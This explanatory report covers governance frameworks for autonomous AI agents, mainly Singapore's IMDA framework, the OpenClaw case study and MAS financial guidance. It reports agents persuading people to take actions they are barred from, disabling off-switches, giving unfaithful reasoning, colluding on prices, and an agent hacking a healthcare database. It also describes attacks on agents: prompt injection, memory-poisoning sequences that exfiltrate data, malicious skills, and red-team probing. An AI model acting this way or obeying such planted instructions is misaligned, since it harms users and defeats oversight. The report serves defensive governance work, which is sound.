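# Governance Frameworks for Autonomous AI Agents and Their Relation to Sector Rules

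## What AI agents are and what kinds of rules apply to them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as databases, browsers or payment services. Agentic AI means systems made of one or more such agents. Companies already use them to write software, answer customers and automate office work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents from 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Governments, standards bodies and financial supervisors have begun to say how organisations should govern these systems. The rules that apply to agents include general frameworks, meaning guidance or law on AI that applies across the economy, and sector rules, which cover one industry such as banking or medicine. Many sector rules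 are older than AI agents and do not mention them.

AI agents have no settled definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead describes common features: agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Staufer and colleagues, who catalogued 30 widely used agents, also decline to pick a definition. They use entry tests, including whether a system can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and whether it can change things on a computer as well as read them. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the competing criteria, most products called agents are not fully autonomous. A rule that applied just to "agents" would therefore invite argument about which products count, so it is usually more productive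 to ask what a given system is allowed to do and who checks it.

### From chatbot to agent

Suppose the owner of a broken washing machine asks an AI system to find a replacement under £400 that fits a 60 cm gap and get it delivered by Saturday. An agent can open the shop's website, check the stock and pay. A chatbot replies with text, so it may list suitable machines, but the owner still has to place the order.

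IMDA's list of components shows what the agent needs for this. The central component is a model, usually a large language model, which interprets the request and chooses what to do next. The company that offers the agent writes instructions in ordinary language to define its role and limits. Memory holds earlier information, such as the delivery address. A simple chatbot application also has these three parts. The agent adds planning (search, check the dimensions, compare delivery dates, order, and start again if the machine is out of stock) and tools, here a browser and a payment service, which let it carry out the plan outside the conversation.

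Protocols are the standard formats for all this communication. The Model Context Protocol, from the AI company Anthropic, connects agents to tools. Google's Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to one another, so the buyer's agent could deal with the shop's agent. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol at the end of 2025. Only six, all of them products for businesses, supported Agent2Agent. IMDA also counts two safety components: controls, such as a spending limit that the payment service enforces, and a log of what the agent did.

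### Action-space and autonomy

Discussions of risk focus mostly on an agent's action-space and its autonomy, which people often confuse. The action-space is the range of actions the agent may take, set by its tools, access and transaction rights. Autonomy is the degree to which it decides for itself when and how to act towards its goal.

An agent can have a large action-space but little autonomy, or the reverse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs in the background all day, processing large volumes of sums without supervision. This agent has high autonomy but little of what the essay calls "agency", which is close to IMDA's "action-space". IMDA gives the opposite example of a software engineering agent that can browse the web and modify files, but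 only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. If the same agent could write and deploy code independently, it would have both a large action-space and high autonomy. If it could only read files but could search them as it liked, it would have a small action-space and considerable autonomy.

An organisation can reduce risk by limiting either an agent's authority or its autonomy. For example, it can take the payment tool away, or it can leave the tool in place and require a signature. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make independently of how capable the agent is. Larsen (2025), in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, says the same of both autonomy and authority, comparing a robot vacuum cleaner (medium autonomy, low authority) with a personal assistant that reaches across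 several systems and sensitive data. The argument seems right, but commercial pressure favours more autonomy, because an agent that keeps stopping to ask saves its owner less time.

### Four levels of human involvement

Graded scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the car industry has its own scale for automated driving. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA cites their essay for its own four-level scale. The last column below matches the two scales by interpreting their descriptions, since IMDA does not match them itself.

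| Level in Singapore's framework | What the person does | The washing machine | Nearest role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | The owner approves each search, each form and the payment | Operator |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | The owner swaps the chosen model for another and confirms the order | Collaborator |
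| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount | The agent orders anything up to £400 and asks above that | Approver |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | The owner finds out from the receipt | Observer |

The governance framework leaves out the consultant role. At that level, the agent leads the planning and asks the user for preferences and expertise, while the user may be unable to take over directly. The omission is understandable because being asked for an opinion is different from having to authorise something.

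The first three rows are forms of what regulators call a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. In the third row, this applies to only a few actions. A condition that requires the agent to stop and ask, such as the £400 limit, is an approval trigger. With a human on the loop, a person watches the agent and can intervene, but need not approve each action. The observer in Feng and colleagues' essay only just meets this definition, through access to activity logs and an emergency off-switch. An organisation that only audits its agent's actions a week later has nobody on the loop in any useful sense, even though IMDA's fourth level would cover it.

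Real products rarely sit at one level. Staufer and colleagues placed chat assistants mostly at Feng and colleagues' levels one to three and browser agents at four and five. Business platforms moved between these two ranges. People configured the agent closely at the design stage, but an incoming email or database change could then trigger it with nobody involved. ChatGPT Agent asked for approval at sensitive steps such as a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser proceeded on its own once started. Four of the 30 products had no documented way to stop the agent. These findings describe the products at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and did not test the agents.

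An agent's autonomy level also doesn't measure how carefully a person checks its requests. Feng and colleagues point out that if an agent needs only a simple approval to carry out a risky task, it is about as risky as an agent that needs no approval. The usual explanation for careless approval is automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much. The bias is worse when the system has usually been right, because each new request looks just like the harmless ones before it.

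### Why acting changes the governance problem

A chatbot mostly causes harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it has written. Agents can cause harm directly, as Staufer and colleagues note. When they do, there is no reader who might catch the mistake before it takes effect.

Whether anyone can repair the mistake depends on the action. In IMDA's examples, an agent can move a meeting it put on the wrong day but cannot take back an email it sent to an outside party. Some actions, such as agreeing to a contract or a sale, also create obligations. If the washing-machine agent orders a 70 cm model, the harm may be a return fee. If a company's agent deletes a production database or sends a large payment to a fraudster, the company may be unable to undo it.

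Mistakes are more likely in longer tasks. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, and nothing corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time (0.99^50). An early mistake can also distort every later step. In IMDA's example, an agent in a supply chain invents an inventory figure, and later steps order far too much or too little stock because of it.

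When several agents work together, one agent's error can spread to the next because the receiving agent tends to accept faulty output as valid input, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The paper cites a study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, in which a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers injected faults into the messages between agents, over 29,000 runs. In 21% of failures, there was no immediate sign of a problem. Agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53% of tasks, because the correct information could arrive by another path, compared with about 3% for agents in a sequence or a hierarchy. Because the researchers planted the faults,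 the experiment measured how far errors spread but not how often they arise.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), designs with a verification step contained errors better than those in which agents worked independently, on both measures of error the paper compares. But a checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may miss the same errors, and nearly all the products in Staufer and colleagues' index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

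The remaining difficulty is deciding who is responsible for what an agent does. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy the ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Each party could have done more to prevent this, and each can plausibly blame the others. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the service could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld the agent's ability to spend money, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

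In business the chain is longer. The developer builds the model or the agent, though sometimes one company supplies the model and another the agent. The deployer uses it in its own business. Platform and tool providers often come in between. Definitions vary, and Shavit and colleagues also count a company that builds an application on someone else's model as a deployer. The chain is hard to govern because knowledge does not pass from one company to the next. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes suppliers who keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons, and risks that arise only when several suppliers' products interact. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that a model's provider cannot foresee every tool and setting in which others will use it, but that some problems, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to fix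 in the model than in each product built on it.

IMDA says that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would instead divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a customer who has lost money needs one identifiable firm to complain to, and that firm can then seek compensation from its supplier if their contract allows it. A small deployer's contract with a very large model developer may not.

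### Early proposals

Shavit and colleagues published their paper in 2023, when, they wrote, systems such as GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They proposed seven practices: test whether the agent suits the task, limit the actions it can take and require approval for important ones, give it cautious defaults, make its activity legible, monitor it automatically, make its actions attributable to someone, and keep the ability to switch it off. They acknowledged that an agent barred from some action might email a person and persuade them to take it instead, and that people who must approve many requests quickly will consider each one less. They made no strong recommendation on how to structure accountability. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), another early governance paper, distinguished agents from systems that only aid human decisions or produce outputs without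 acting in the world. Neither paper was binding, but much of their vocabulary reappears in the official documents of 2026.

### Four kinds of instrument

The official documents differ a great deal in their force, and their titles are a poor guide to it.

A voluntary framework is advice on good practice from a government or other body. Singapore's is one, and a firm that ignores it faces no penalty. But organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Voluntary advice can also gain legal weight over time. Shavit and colleagues hoped that agreed practices might inform how courts judge whether a company took reasonable care, in which case a firm that had ignored well-known advice would have to justify doing so.

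Technical standards set out requirements in enough detail for an auditor to check them. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A firm that ignores a standard cannot obtain the certificate and may lose customers who insist on one, but it breaks no law unless a statute or contract makes the standard compulsory. Certificates provide modest evidence about agents. Staufer and colleagues found some documented compliance standard for 25 of the 30 products they studied, but only four had a published safety assessment of the agent itself rather than the underlying model.

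Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of what it expects of the firms it supervises, and it matters mainly in regulated industries such as banking. It is not itself law, but it shapes inspections. A bank that disregards it can expect the supervisor to ask questions and then demand that it fix the problem. If the problem also breaches a binding duty, such as a requirement to control operational risk, the supervisor can use its legal powers. Guidance is therefore much less optional for a bank than a voluntary framework is for a retailer.

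Breaking binding law can lead to penalties, orders or liability to the people harmed. The main example written for AI is the European Union's AI Act, which sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems and deployers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, to makers of defective software and components. The paper also discusses *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, a case that tests how far laws written with humans in mind apply to breaches by a company's models and agents.

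Much of the binding law that applies to AI agents does not mention AI. Technology-neutral regulation governs an activity or outcome in the same way whatever technology a firm uses, so payment rules also cover payments made by an agent. Which rules apply often depends on the regulatory perimeter, the line between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not. An agent that only orders washing machines will normally fall outside financial regulation, but one that also arranges the credit to pay for them may fall within it.

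## Singapore's general framework for AI agents

The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is a voluntary guide for any organisation that deploys AI agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Josephine Teo, who heads the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. IMDA based it on a 2020 framework for AI in general and updated it to version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

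Contributors to the framework include banks, consultancies and large sellers of agents such as Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, so it collects practices that companies already consider workable. Most of its case studies are companies' accounts of their own systems, in which they report savings more often than error rates.

### Five harmful outcomes

IMDA starts by listing five harmful outcomes an agent can cause. Erroneous actions are mistakes, such as booking a medical appointment on the wrong date or writing code with a security hole. Unauthorised actions go beyond what the agent is allowed to do, such as skipping an approval that company policy requires. Biased or unfair actions include favouring certain suppliers in procurement or certain candidates in hiring. Data breaches may occur when an attacker exploits the agent or when the agent fails to recognise a file as confidential. An agent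 with write access can also corrupt the data. The fifth outcome is disruption to connected systems, such as when an agent deletes a production codebase or floods another company's service with requests.

One event can fall under several of these headings. For example, if hidden instructions on a web page cause an agent to email out a customer list, an attack known as prompt injection, the result is both an unauthorised action and a data breach. The headings help a firm estimate the damage, but the firm has to look for causes separately. IMDA traces these causes to the agent's components. The agent may misinterpret what the user wanted when it plans, call the wrong tool, or give the right tool the wrong input, and a server it connects to may contain malicious code. Most of these weaknesses also exist in ordinary software and language models.

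Version 1.5 added system-wide risks to the framework. An agent can finish a harmful action before monitoring catches it, and people who must watch it continuously get tired. A company may also lose track of how many agents it has, which IMDA calls agent sprawl. Agents that work together may interpret the same request differently or pursue conflicting goals, as when a customer support agent grants refunds that a revenue protection agent blocks. Pricing agents at rival companies might settle on higher prices without being instructed to collude. Researchers have studied this behaviour in pricing algorithms and are now studying it in language-model agents.

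IMDA acknowledges that researchers still don't know how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk. Testing each agent alone can't answer this, because the risks come from how the agents interact. Assessing these risks is even harder when one of the agents belongs to another company, which may not let anyone inspect it.

### Choosing the task

The framework has four dimensions: assessing and bounding risks in advance, human accountability, technical controls, and end-user responsibility. Under the first dimension, IMDA lists factors that raise the impact or likelihood of a failure, which are summarized in the table.

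| Factor | What it raises | Lower-risk example | Higher-risk example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Executing financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Customer data, especially if the agent's memory lasts between sessions |
| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading a database | Changing it, or operating a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing an outside party |
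| External systems | Both | A knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | The open web |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Using its own judgement at every step |
| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing action points from a transcript | Applying a nuanced data-sharing policy |
| Outside provider | Likelihood | An in-house agent | A vendor's agent with limited transparency |
| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that hand tasks to one another |

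The factors of outside provision and system complexity are new in version 1.5. IMDA does not weight the factors or set a pass mark for any of them, so two firms could rate the same agent quite differently. It also says ordinary software with fixed steps suits some tasks better than an agent.

Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, applied similar factors when it replaced its own system for handling IT requests with an agent. Before launch, it scored every type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests fell into the lowest tier, which includes password resets, access requests and status inquiries. For these, the agent proposes a solution, and the employee who made the request confirms it or objects. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's recorded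 reasoning biweekly.

Another 30% of requests, such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems, are moderately severe and only partly reversible. The agent checks the logs, identifies the probable cause and proposes a repair, but an engineer must sign off before it acts. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which are production deployments and changes to security or permissions.

The replacement took 45 days and saves Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees. Without error rates, it is hard to tell whether the company drew its tiers in the right places. The lowest tier looks doubtful because an approved access request gives somebody access, which is not obviously different from the permission changes that Dayos keeps away from the agent. Attackers also pose as employees who have forgotten their passwords, and in those cases the attacker is the one confirming the agent's proposal.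 Dayos could cancel the access afterwards, but it could not recover data copied before the next audit. Sorting actions by severity, reversibility and ease of review still seems a good method, provided that someone also asks how an attacker might use each action classed as reversible.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) addresses that question in *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. CSA consulted on the addendum from 22 October to 31 December 2025 and released it on 17 June 2026. Under the addendum, the system's owner maps the agent's workflow, looks for points where an attacker could exploit it, and chooses controls for each stage of development. Its worked examples include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. IMDA refers firms to CSA's draft for a related technique, taint tracing, which follows untrusted data (such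 as the text of an incoming email) through every part of the system it can reach.

### Limits on tools, access and identity

Once a firm has chosen a task, it should give the agent only the tools and data that the task needs. IMDA also suggests set procedures for routine work, isolated environments for risky steps such as running code, and a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Where possible, the firm should enforce these limits in the surrounding software instead of relying on the agent's instructions. An agent may misread or ignore an instruction to leave a database alone, but it is much less likely to get into the database if it has no credentials for it.

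The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, is the framework's most thorough example. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Salaries and account numbers stay inside a secure hardware environment, so the agent sees only reference codes and cannot leak the figures. The hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and records the attempt in a log that nobody can alter. These controls protect strongly against theft and runaway payments. They would be less effective against a false expense claim that falls within the limits, or a ceiling that the director set too high. Terminal 3 sells this kind of technology, so it has an interest in presenting it well.

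Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, restricts its agents' authority further. The agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo on the source of a client's wealth. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and human reviewers validate the result.

To enforce limits like these, a firm also needs to know which agent is acting and for whom. IMDA recommends that firms give each agent its own verifiable identity, issued by a central system and tied to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. Permissions should expire, and the agent should not be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

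Current identity systems handle some of this poorly because they usually assume one user with fixed permissions, whereas an agent may serve several people with different rights or create other agents to do part of the work. IMDA therefore describes its advice on identity as interim practice. After applying these limits, a firm still has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

### Who answers for the agent

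The second dimension of IMDA's framework breaks the deployer's accountability into specific responsibilities. Inside the organisation, senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and set the approach to risk. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, security teams set protections and look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems. IMDA gives this division as an example, since companies differ.

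Dividing work on an AI agent among several teams can leave nobody responsible for the whole. PwC Singapore addresses this by naming a "use case owner" for the agents that draft its internal reports. One team advises on risk, another builds and maintains the system, and specialists review each draft, but the owner stays accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight.

Version 1.5 separates parties outside the organisation into platform providers and the companies that build agent systems or applications. The distinction is useful because a firm may buy a recruitment agent that runs on a platform owned by a company other than the seller. If the platform provider holds the activity logs, the seller may struggle to keep a promise to investigate errors without the provider's cooperation.

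Deployers manage suppliers mainly through contracts and purchasing decisions. IMDA advises deployers to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to ask suppliers for narrowly scoped access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of each agent's tool calls. If a supplier can't offer these, the deployer should consider another product or reduce the agent's role, for example by withholding sensitive data. The framework does not oblige suppliers to cooperate, so a deployer's bargaining power depends on its willingness to switch to another supplier.

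### Human approval and whether it still works

IMDA considers it impractical for people to oversee every agent workflow continuously, so it recommends human approval at checkpoints. These can include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice the median length. Users may also set their own approval triggers.

The framework's advice on payments is ambiguous. IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that can require human approval. Yet at the third of its four levels of human involvement, an agent needs approval only for payments above a predefined amount. A firm could cite the framework to support requiring approval for every payment or only for those above a set amount.

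Approval requests should give reviewers a short explanation that makes the risk clear, not a long log. Reviewers may need to edit an agent's plan as well as accept or reject it, and a firm can require written reasons for high-risk decisions. Reviewers also need enough expertise to judge the action; someone who cannot program may be unable to judge an agent's code. IMDA warns reviewers that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. If the reviewer is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default.

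Version 1.5 added two checks for automation bias: how often reviewers reject or modify the agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to review them (the response time). A low override rate or very fast responses may mean people are approving requests without reading them.

These measures are worth collecting but hard to interpret. If each of an agent's requests has an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 requests contain none. A perfectly attentive reviewer would then have an override rate of zero, the same as a reviewer who approves everything. A firm could learn more by planting some bad requests and counting how many its reviewers catch.

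Another way to keep reviewers attentive is to ask for their approval less often. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without permission but needs it to edit files or run system commands. Permission to edit lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent within a project. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language before asking for approval. Permanent approval saves time, but a later command can resemble an approved one and be more dangerous. CodeBuddy therefore asks again if it detects a suspicious variation, such as a command that fetches the usual documentation but also writes an unexpected file. Users rely heavily on this detection, because they aren't asked about the variations it misses.

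### Testing, rollout and monitoring

Under the third dimension, IMDA advises firms to test whether an agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses the right tools correctly and handles errors. Firms should examine the whole workflow as well as the final output, and run each test repeatedly because an agent may behave differently on the same input. They should also jointly test agents that will work together.

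Google and three Singapore government agencies tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent helped with applications for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need. Its logged reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it had. The testers could try to correct these errors, though IMDA's warning about written reasoning also applies here. In another trial, an agent testing the safety of outside chatbots sometimes visited arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to.

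Tests can also target a single risk. City Developments Limited, a property company, worried that its internal agent would reveal data to unauthorised staff. The consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in through seven user accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about forbidden areas. For example, it used an account with access only to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. Knovel compared the answers with those given to authorised users. It also gave the agent partly correct system instructions to see whether its tendency to be helpful would make it fill in the missing parts.

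Testing cannot cover every situation, so IMDA recommends a gradual rollout. GovTech, the government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. At first, only its own employees could use them, only on non-critical systems, and without connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a route to approved servers. The second phase, which was starting in May 2026, extends access to other agencies and later to contractors. Developers had found constant approval requests tiring, so GovTech also let the agents run some commands in an isolated environment without approval.

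Once an agent is running, the firm should decide which events trigger an alert and what happens next. A minor anomaly can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require stopping the agent until someone has reviewed it. IMDA suggests that agents can monitor other agents, but it also recommends some human review and logs that nobody can delete failures from.

Version 1.5 added change management, because a small modification to one agent can have large effects elsewhere in a connected system. A firm defines in advance which changes require a review and how thorough each review should be. A refined prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full one. Change management seems especially important when a supplier updates the underlying model, since the agent can then change without any action by the deployer.

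On 14 October 2026, IMDA launched a starter kit to help firms test AI agents for safety. It covers the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). The launch followed reports of agents acting in unintended ways. IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms (AsiaOne, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*). Accreditation could particularly help smaller deployers, since few of them can judge a testing firm's competence themselves.

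### What users need to know

The fourth dimension distinguishes people who deal with a company's agent, such as customers, from employees who use agents in their own work. IMDA says companies should tell the first group, at the point of interaction, that they are dealing with an agent. Companies should also explain what the agent can do, how it uses personal data and which human to contact if it malfunctions. The software company Workday gives users of its internal recruitment agent a factsheet that also covers the agent's limits. For example, the agent can compare candidates with a job's requirements but cannot make hiring decisions.

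Employees need this information plus training in common failures, such as an agent that gets stuck in a loop after an error. They also need to keep practising the work themselves. If agents take over the entry-level tasks that new staff normally learn from, a company may find during an outage that nobody knows how to do the job by hand. IMDA recommends identifying the core skills of each role and giving people enough work to retain them.

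All this depends on a company knowing which tools its staff use. AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026) reports that an employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang used an AI-generated script to send emails, which led to the exposure of more than 95,000 customers' addresses. A script is simpler than an agent, but staff can adopt either without telling those responsible for security.

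### OpenClaw as a test case

IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), dated 14 May, applies all four dimensions to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that people use through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. OpenClaw can read local files, run commands, answer customers and remember earlier work. Its use grew very quickly after its release in November 2025. It is a demanding test for the framework because it began as a hobby project with few security controls.

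By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities. Over 100 were high-severity and over 10 were critical, meaning a remote attacker could easily take full control. Developers have fixed many, but new ones keep appearing. Other problems come from OpenClaw's default settings. The agent has the same access rights as the person who installs it, so an attacker who takes it over can reach that person's files and stored credentials. In a shared Slack channel, it may follow instructions from anyone who posts. It may also send private files to the company that provides its AI model without the user realising.

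Add-ons called "skills" are another risk. The security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills in OpenClaw's public marketplace on 1 February 2026, and 824 by 16 February. Some skills that looked like video downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers contained data-stealing software.

Long-term memory lets an attacker build up an attack over time. In IMDA's example, one planted instruction tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. Another tells it to export any such collection to an external backup. Each instruction looks harmless alone, but together they make the agent send the data to the attacker the next time it prepares a report. Restarting the agent does not help because the instructions remain in its memory.

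IMDA advises organisations not to use the open-source version in critical systems, and individuals not to use it for financial transactions. It recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything, running them on a separate device or cloud server, and giving each its own accounts. The agent should never hold real passwords. It can send a request with a placeholder, and a separate service can insert the password before forwarding the request. The off-switch, the logs and the limits on network access should also be outside the agent's reach, since an agent that can disable its off-switch "is not contained".

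The system around an agent should also block any action that needs human approval until someone approves it, because the agent can fail to follow a written instruction to ask first. IMDA suggests testing this by telling the agent to clean up a folder, then checking that it stops and shows a preview before deleting anything. The tester should also refuse permission and see what the agent does. If an attacker compromises the agent, the owner should rebuild it from a clean copy.

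The advice draws on experience at GovTech, CSA, Microsoft, Tencent and other organisations. IMDA does not measure how much the advice reduces risk, but most of it is ordinary security practice, and each step addresses a specific weakness. The effort required is a bigger problem. A company with a security team can set up isolated servers and a password service, but many people chose OpenClaw because it was easy to install, and they may be unable or unwilling to do the same.

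IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs broad access to be useful, but wants users to take on the risk deliberately, not because they overlooked a setting. Safer default settings would protect more people than a list of precautions. IMDA mentions more secure versions, such as Nvidia's NemoClaw, but it wrote the framework for organisations that deploy agents and gives much less advice to the developers who choose the defaults.

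### Legal duties and the case for binding rules

Although the framework is voluntary, other laws still apply to what a company does with an agent. MDDI (2026) gave examples in a parliamentary reply of 7 July 2026. Employers that use AI will have to comply with the fair-employment requirements of the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. The police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams, and a separate law prohibits certain manipulated content about election candidates. There are also sector guidelines, including the central bank's on AI risk and the health ministry's on AI in healthcare. MDDI said that such guidelines may not require compliance at first but help regulators consider future policies. A voluntary framework may therefore lead to regulation, although the ministry has not committed to this.

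Member of Parliament Sylvia Lim asked how the government could ensure meaningful human accountability without explicitly requiring disclosure that an agent is involved, and what would turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) replied on 6 May 2026 that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and that the framework already encourages disclosure. It promised to monitor how sectors use agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not say what would trigger binding rules.

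Two other members got similar answers. Alex Yeo asked in July which risk thresholds would justify regulation and whether the government would require human oversight of automated decisions that materially affect people. MDDI answered that regulation depends on how an organisation uses the technology, what kind of harm is involved and whether existing measures work. Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to companies whose agents act without human review of each decision. MDDI (2026) replied on 5 August that controls should match the system's risk and autonomy. On tighter rules, it referred Cai to its July answer. This leaves deployers unsure how much care a court would expect of them.

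The government has a reasonable case for waiting. Agents are changing quickly, and IMDA had to revise its framework within four months. Laws against unfair hiring or fraud also apply without anyone having to define an agent. But such laws work best when the victim can recognise the harm. An applicant who does not know that an agent rejected them has little reason to suspect bias. Lim's point about disclosure therefore seems the strongest criticism, and a duty to disclose would be easy to comply with even if agents change a great deal.

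The issue became more urgent after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. On 7 October 2026, the senior minister of state Tan Kiat How told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, but that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them for more autonomous systems. Elysia Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*, reported that the existing measures include requirements on risk management and incident reporting. The minister added that sector regulators already work with critical infrastructure operators on voluntary and compulsory safeguards. No Singapore agency had received a report of an attack by an unsupervised agent.

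In the Australian case, OpenAI discovered the breach in August, two months after it happened, and alerted the authorities weeks later. Another member, Alex Yam, asked whether AI developers must promptly notify Singapore of such incidents. According to AsiaOne, the minister welcomed companies that take responsibility but said that Singapore could not wait for others to report attacks and that its own organisations had to protect themselves. The minister cited no duty for developers to notify Singapore, but said that the government would keep reviewing the incident reporting rules. On 4 November, AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported another minister's statement that the government was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and international partners.

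## Singapore's guidance for AI agents in finance

A bank in Singapore can follow IMDA's framework like any other company, but it also answers to the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor. On 7 October 2026, MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, which set out what it expects of financial firms that use AI, including agents. MAS has also published two practical documents that it developed with the industry. The MindForge toolkit of March 2026 covers AI risk management in general. The white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) of July 2026 proposes a way to check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect.

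Of these, only the Guidelines are supervisory guidance. Unlike MAS's notices, they are not legally binding, but MAS may consider whether a firm has departed from them when it assesses the firm's risk. The notices also apply to agents. For example, a bank must tell MAS within an hour of discovering a serious system failure or security breach, even if an agent caused it.

### Scope and dates

Benicia Tan (2026) reported in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the Guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists generative AI and AI agents among the forms they cover. A bank therefore doesn't have to decide whether a product is an agent to know that the Guidelines apply.

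The MAS Guidelines apply to financial institutions. A software company that sells a bank an agent for matching invoices has no duties under them unless it is itself a financial institution.

MAS expects firms to meet Sections 3 and 4 of the Guidelines, on oversight and risk management systems, from 7 October 2027. They have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6, on controls over the AI life cycle and the capabilities a firm needs.

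This order makes sense, since a bank can't choose controls for agents it hasn't found. But it leaves a year in which a bank should know that it has a high-risk agent and MAS doesn't yet expect the full set of life-cycle controls. A bank that launches a payment agent in 2027 would be unwise to wait for the second date to add those controls, because the binding notices already apply and it is much easier to build in logs and approval steps at the start than to add them to a running system.

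### What the board decides

MAS expects a firm's board and senior management to oversee AI risks and make clear who is accountable for them. Their duties include setting the firm's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk it will accept, and establishing policies and procedures to keep the firm within it. The November 2025 draft also asked them to foster a suitable risk culture and to cover AI in the firm's existing risk management, according to Chambers and Partners' *Fintech 2026* (2026).

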